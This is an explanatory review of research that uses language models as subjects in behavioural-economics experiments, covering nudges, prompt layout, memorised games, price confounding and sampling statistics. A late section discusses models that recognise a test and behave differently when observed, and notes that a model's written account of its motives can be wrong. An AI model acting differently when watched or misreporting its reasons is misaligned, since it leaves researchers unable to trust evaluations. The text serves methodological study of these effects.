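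Horton and his co-authors took one of their examples from a 1986 survey, which asked about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm. About 82% of people called this unfair or very unfair. The researchers gave GPT-4 the question with new prices from $16 to $100 and six political outlooks, from socialist to libertarian. GPT-4 generally judged larger increases to be less fair, and its judgments were milder when it was given a conservative or libertarian outlook.

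Imitation complicates studies of the model itself, because a model may respond to a bonus only because people do. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how carefully models copy people. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, exchange one for one, and that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas, and so on, or the reverse. The model then chose between a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a sure amount of one currency. Since the lottery always pays 10 units, a sure 10 is worth the same and a sure 5 is worth half as much.

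In 37.5% of runs with a sure amount of 10, the model took it only in the currency that people preferred. This was harmless because the options were worth the same. When the sure amount was 5, the model still followed the human preference in 17% of runs, which cost it half the money.

In the control condition, the reported choices revealed no preference for either currency. People chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, as anyone who valued the two currencies equally would. The models still copied the supposed preference about as strongly as in the first experiment, with an effect size of 0.72 compared with 0.61 or 0.82 (the study prints both figures for the first experiment). In its written answers, GPT-4o always inferred that people liked the chosen currency better.

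The control is flawed because the prompt still began by stating that people "tend to treat them differently", which encourages the reader to look for a preference. Some people might have drawn the same conclusion, but the study had no human participants for comparison.

Models also copied biases from descriptions of experiments. Yechiam and Tarabeih described a fictitious study of people who could accept or refuse coin tosses with a gain of $6 and a loss of $2 to $7. The models became more reluctant to risk losses if the people had been reluctant, and the effect was about the same for a sample of 43 people as for one of 10,583. Real research had a similar effect. GPT-4o weighted losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains with no abstract to read, and 1.79 times as heavily after reading an abstract that reported strong loss aversion in people. However, some of this effect came from the prompt,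 which told the model to answer using only the information provided.

The most effective remedy tested was to ask about all the coin tosses together instead of one at a time. The description of human behaviour then changed GPT-4o's answers only where the gain equalled the loss, so that copying the behaviour cost no money on average. Experimenters can also leave descriptions of human behaviour out of the prompt, but they can't remove them from the training data.

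### Defaults, suggestions and layout

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, for example by marking one of them as the default. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) tests how strongly nudges affect models, using a game adapted from a 2023 study of people. The player picks one of several baskets, each holding between 0 and 10 of every type of prize. If an A prize is worth 19 points and a B prize 11, a basket with eight As and three Bs is worth 8 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 185 points. The player sees what each prize is worth, but usually has to give up 2 points to reveal how many of one type a basket holds. The prize values always add up to 30 points and the average count is 5, so a player who picks at random earns 150 points on average, while an optimal policy earns 183.6.

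In the first experiment, the game's default choice was the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value. The player could accept it at once or decline it and play as usual. The table gives average earnings after subtracting the cost of revealing.

| | Without a default | With a default |
|---|---|---|
| People | 160.9 | 174.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 146.5 | 179.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 143.0 | 179.5 |
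| GPT-4o | 162.7 | 179.5 |
| o3-mini | 158.9 | 179.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 151.1 | 177.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 159.6 | 175.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148.3 | 179.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 163.0 | 178.3 |

People ended up with the default basket 88% of the time, compared with 51% when it wasn't marked as the default. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku took it almost every time. Cherep and colleagues call this hypersensitivity, but it was also a good strategy, because the models earned more than people did and came within about 4 points of the optimum. Worryingly, most of the models accepted the default just as readily when another basket was better.

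A second nudge shows how this can lower a model's score. At the start of some rounds, the game suggested a basket chosen at random and revealed its highest count for free. People took the suggestion 37% of the time, and the models took it between 62% and 99% of the time. People earned 172 points in these rounds, while no model averaged more than 159. Without the suggestion, GPT-4o and people had both earned 171.

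The third nudge cut the cost of revealing one type of prize from 3 points to 1, which gave players a real incentive to look there first. People looked there first 81% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 93% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 98%, but most of the other models did so less often than people. The models were therefore more sensitive to some nudges than to others. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor examples of human play removed their sensitivity to nudges.

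These results suggest another explanation for why models usually picked the task with a promised reward in the experiment by Nahum and colleagues. The promise also made that task stand out, and perhaps made it look recommended. A useful control would add to one of the tasks a sentence of similar length that does not mention a reward.

The layout of a prompt can matter more than the payoffs. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They gave each agent a strategic character who wanted to maximise its payoff, described in a paragraph, bullet points or a table. GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet points than with the paragraph. The layout changed cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash,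 but by only about 1 point in DeepSeek-V3.2.

Ye and colleagues recommend repeating an experiment with several equivalent wordings and several models before drawing a conclusion, with more checks for bolder claims. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested how often changes to the prompt affect results. In experiments with twelve small open models, rearranging the same information had a reliable effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes of substance, such as a new persona or a request to reason step by step, had one in 56 of 111. Rearrangement can still have a large effect, however, and listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Averaging over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, corrects for this order effect.

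### Human preferences and rational beliefs

Whether a model looks rational also depends on the kind of question. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on sixteen questions that psychologists had used to reveal human biases. Six were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten were about beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely.

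One of the preference questions, from a 1979 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and choose between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both parts offer the same final outcomes, $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first part and gamble in the second.

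Bini and colleagues asked each model every question 100 times. For each model, the table shows the number of questions on which most answers matched the usual human error and the number on which most matched the rational answer.

| | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

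As models advanced, their answers became more human-like on preference questions but more rational on belief questions, which widened the gap between the two. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the preference questions, and its successor Claude 3 Opus did so on four. Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly rational on two of the belief questions, and its successor on all ten. Testing only attitudes to risk would have suggested that models were becoming less rational, while testing only probability puzzles would have suggested the opposite. All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier and none is a reasoning model, so the trend may not have continued.

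The scoring is a little strict. In the two-part question, only a model that took the sure amount both times counted as rational. A model that gambled both times would also be consistent, but it was grouped with other answers.

Telling the models to think of themselves as rational investors raised the share of rational answers by only 4.3 percentage points for preferences and 3.3 points for beliefs. On three of the preference questions, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility brought no improvement. Giving the models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points. This fits Yechiam and Tarabeih's finding that describing a bias to a model can be enough to produce it.

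Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes a model's preferences more human, while more data and computation improve its grasp of probability. Memorisation could also explain both trends. The test questions are famous, and textbooks usually give the common human answer to the preference questions and the correct answer to the belief questions, so a larger model may have memorised more of these answers.

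### Games the model has read about

Researchers have two main ways to test whether a model is relying on memory of a game. The first is to keep the game's structure and change its appearance. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt never names the game, and the players choose between blue and yellow. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguises tic-tac-toe more thoroughly, as a game in which two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9 and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The two games are equivalent because the numbers can be arranged in a three-by-three magic square, where the sets of three that add up to 15 are the rows, columns and diagonals.

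Disguising a well-known experiment with a new story may not stop the model from recognising it. The new story can also give the model different reasons to act, as when Cook and colleagues turned a gift to a stranger into a discount for an institutional buyer.

The second method keeps a game's familiar appearance but changes the payoffs so that the well-known answer is wrong. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) includes a game called Prisoner's Delight. If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 10 points and defecting earns 5. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 2. A model that defects in this game may be repeating the memorised answer to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

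Bin Tareaf applied this method to the ultimatum game, with responders considering offers of 10 to 50 points out of 100. In the altered version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting an offer instead of nothing, so a responder who wants points should reject anything below 40. People in ordinary ultimatum games often reject offers of less than about a third of the total. Offers between about 33 and 40 points therefore distinguish a responder who follows the payoffs, and rejects them, from one who follows human custom and accepts them.

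By Bin Tareaf's count, only one of the twelve models moved its boundary to the right place. It was a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the only model trained to reason, and it rejected offers of 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. The count may be slightly harsh on Qwen2.5-7B. Its highest rejected offer rose from 33 to 40, and rejecting 40 loses nothing because rejection also gives 40 points. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when rejection would have given it 40.

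Bin Tareaf considers Qwen3-32B the clearest case of a memorised boundary. It accepted every offer in the usual game. In the altered game it rejected offers up to 30, a cutoff close to the human custom, but accepted 33 and 37, which cost it 7 and 3 points. But a preference for reaching an agreement could produce the same choices. A responder who values an agreement at 8 points would accept every offer in the usual game, and in the altered one would give up 7 points for an agreement but not 10.

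Qwen3-32B's play in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma is better evidence of memorisation. In an altered version where cooperating always paid more, the model never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of the final rounds. The altered payoffs removed the usual reason to defect at the end, and a general tendency to defect would have shown up earlier.

Horton and his co-authors checked their snow-shovel result in a similar way. They translated the question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten versions with other goods and events, such as a bakery that raises the price of bread before a holiday. They report that the pattern held across dozens of such changes. This rules out simple recall of the shovel question, though GPT-4 could still be drawing on what it has read about political views and prices in general.

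### What else a changed price tells the model

An experiment on incentives changes a payment and keeps everything else the same. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that this may not be possible with a prompt. A human shopper already has a history and a local store when the experimenter sets a price, but a model has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out about a simulated shopper, and it can infer those details from the price.

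They tested this with 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the normal level. As the price in the prompt rose, GPT-4o mini also gave higher figures for what the shopper had paid last time and for what a competing product cost. A high price puts shoppers off less if competing products also cost more. In a survey of about 1,000 Americans, people bought less as the price rose, but the model's simulated purchases first rose with the price and then fell, even when the zero prices were excluded.

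The underlying problem is that the prompt can mean two things. It may ask what a shopper would do if someone set the price at $5, or what shoppers do in the situations where the price happens to be $5. In the notation of causal inference, these are

P(purchase | do(price = 5)) and P(purchase | price = 5)

The second question includes whatever else tends to be true when the price is $5. If the two questions have different answers, no model, however capable, can answer both correctly from the same prompt.

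Adding detail to the prompt to fix this can make the results less realistic. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a rival drink, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more. Real shoppers are less attentive to prices. In another test, adding facts about each shopper improved the accuracy of the predictions at first and then reduced it.

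Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment instead, including that the price was drawn at random and the range it was drawn from. This reduced the average error of every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the gap between predicted and actual purchase rates fell from 53 to 40 percentage points. But the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts what customers will do, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from the change of role.

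The same argument applies to rewards. An offer of $1,000 for an answer may suggest to the model that the question is unusually hard, and a larger fine may suggest that the offence is more serious. Telling the model that the amount was chosen at random would remove that inference. An experimenter studying the model's own choices should still ask it to choose, rather than to predict what other people would do.

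### A thousand answers from one model

When a model answers the same question 1,000 times, the answers all come from one set of weights and one prompt, so they don't reflect the differences in taste and history found among 1,000 people. Bini and colleagues nonetheless describe each request to a model as an individual participant. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) estimates how models value features of a hotel room, and treats the variation between answers as sampling noise instead of differences between travellers.

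The distinction matters for how certain a result is. Suppose a researcher asks m models the same question n times each, to estimate how often models in general cooperate. The standard error, a typical size for the estimate's error, is roughly

√( τ²/m + p(1 − p)/(mn) )

Here p is the average rate of cooperation and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across models. Collecting more answers per model shrinks only the second term. With one model, 1,000 answers and p = 0.5, that term alone would give an error of 1.6 percentage points. But τ was 36 points in Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, so the error is about 36 points with one model and still about 10 with twelve, however many answers each one gives. Even the 10-point figure is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the models are a random sample, and several of the twelve came from the same company.

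A company that plans to use one model with one prompt can still use a thousand answers to estimate how often the model will do something. Researchers making broader claims should add models and wordings instead of repetitions, and report each model separately. In repeated games, every move depends on earlier ones, so the whole game should count as one observation, which is how Ye and colleagues analysed their results.

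Personas can make the answers more varied, but the researcher then decides how varied they are. In the snow-shovel study, about half of the combinations of price and political outlook produced the same answer all 100 times, though real conservatives would be unlikely to agree so completely.

Collecting more answers does not correct a consistent bias either. Reusens and colleagues dropped four smaller models from their analysis partly because the models kept choosing whichever room came first. Some of the fitted values implied that the models preferred to pay more.

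### Recognised tests and retired models

If a model realises that it is in an experiment, it might act as its developers would want because it expects someone to check, or it might ignore the payoffs because nobody will pay them. Bin Tareaf asked the models in separate conversations whether they could name each game from its instructions. The models' answers did not predict their behaviour in the altered games. This is mildly reassuring about famous games, but a model can suspect that it is being tested without recognising the particular test.

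Gui and Toubia's remedy makes this problem worse, because it involves telling the model about the experiment. That matters to anyone who wants to know what an agent will do at work, though hardly to a company that wants to forecast its customers. A researcher studying agents could place the same decision inside an ordinary-looking job and compare the choices with those from an openly labelled test. If the choices match, recognising the test probably makes little difference. Searching the model's reasoning for mentions of a test is a weaker check, because what a model writes about its motives can be wrong, as Betley and colleagues found.

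Results also become outdated as new models replace old ones. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of rounds, while Qwen2.5-7B, a later model of the same size from the same company, cooperated in every round. Horton and his co-authors ran their first simulations in 2023 on versions of GPT-3 that are no longer in use, and they expect their newer results to become dated too.

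Researchers can record the exact version they tested, as Gui and Toubia did with a GPT-4o mini release from July 2024. This makes a result easier to interpret, but it doesn't help anyone repeat the result once the company withdraws the model. Open models avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy, although researchers can learn little about the strongest systems from those that run on a single graphics card, like Bin Tareaf's. The most practical answer is to publish experiments as code that others can run on each new model, and Horton and his co-authors have released a software package for this.
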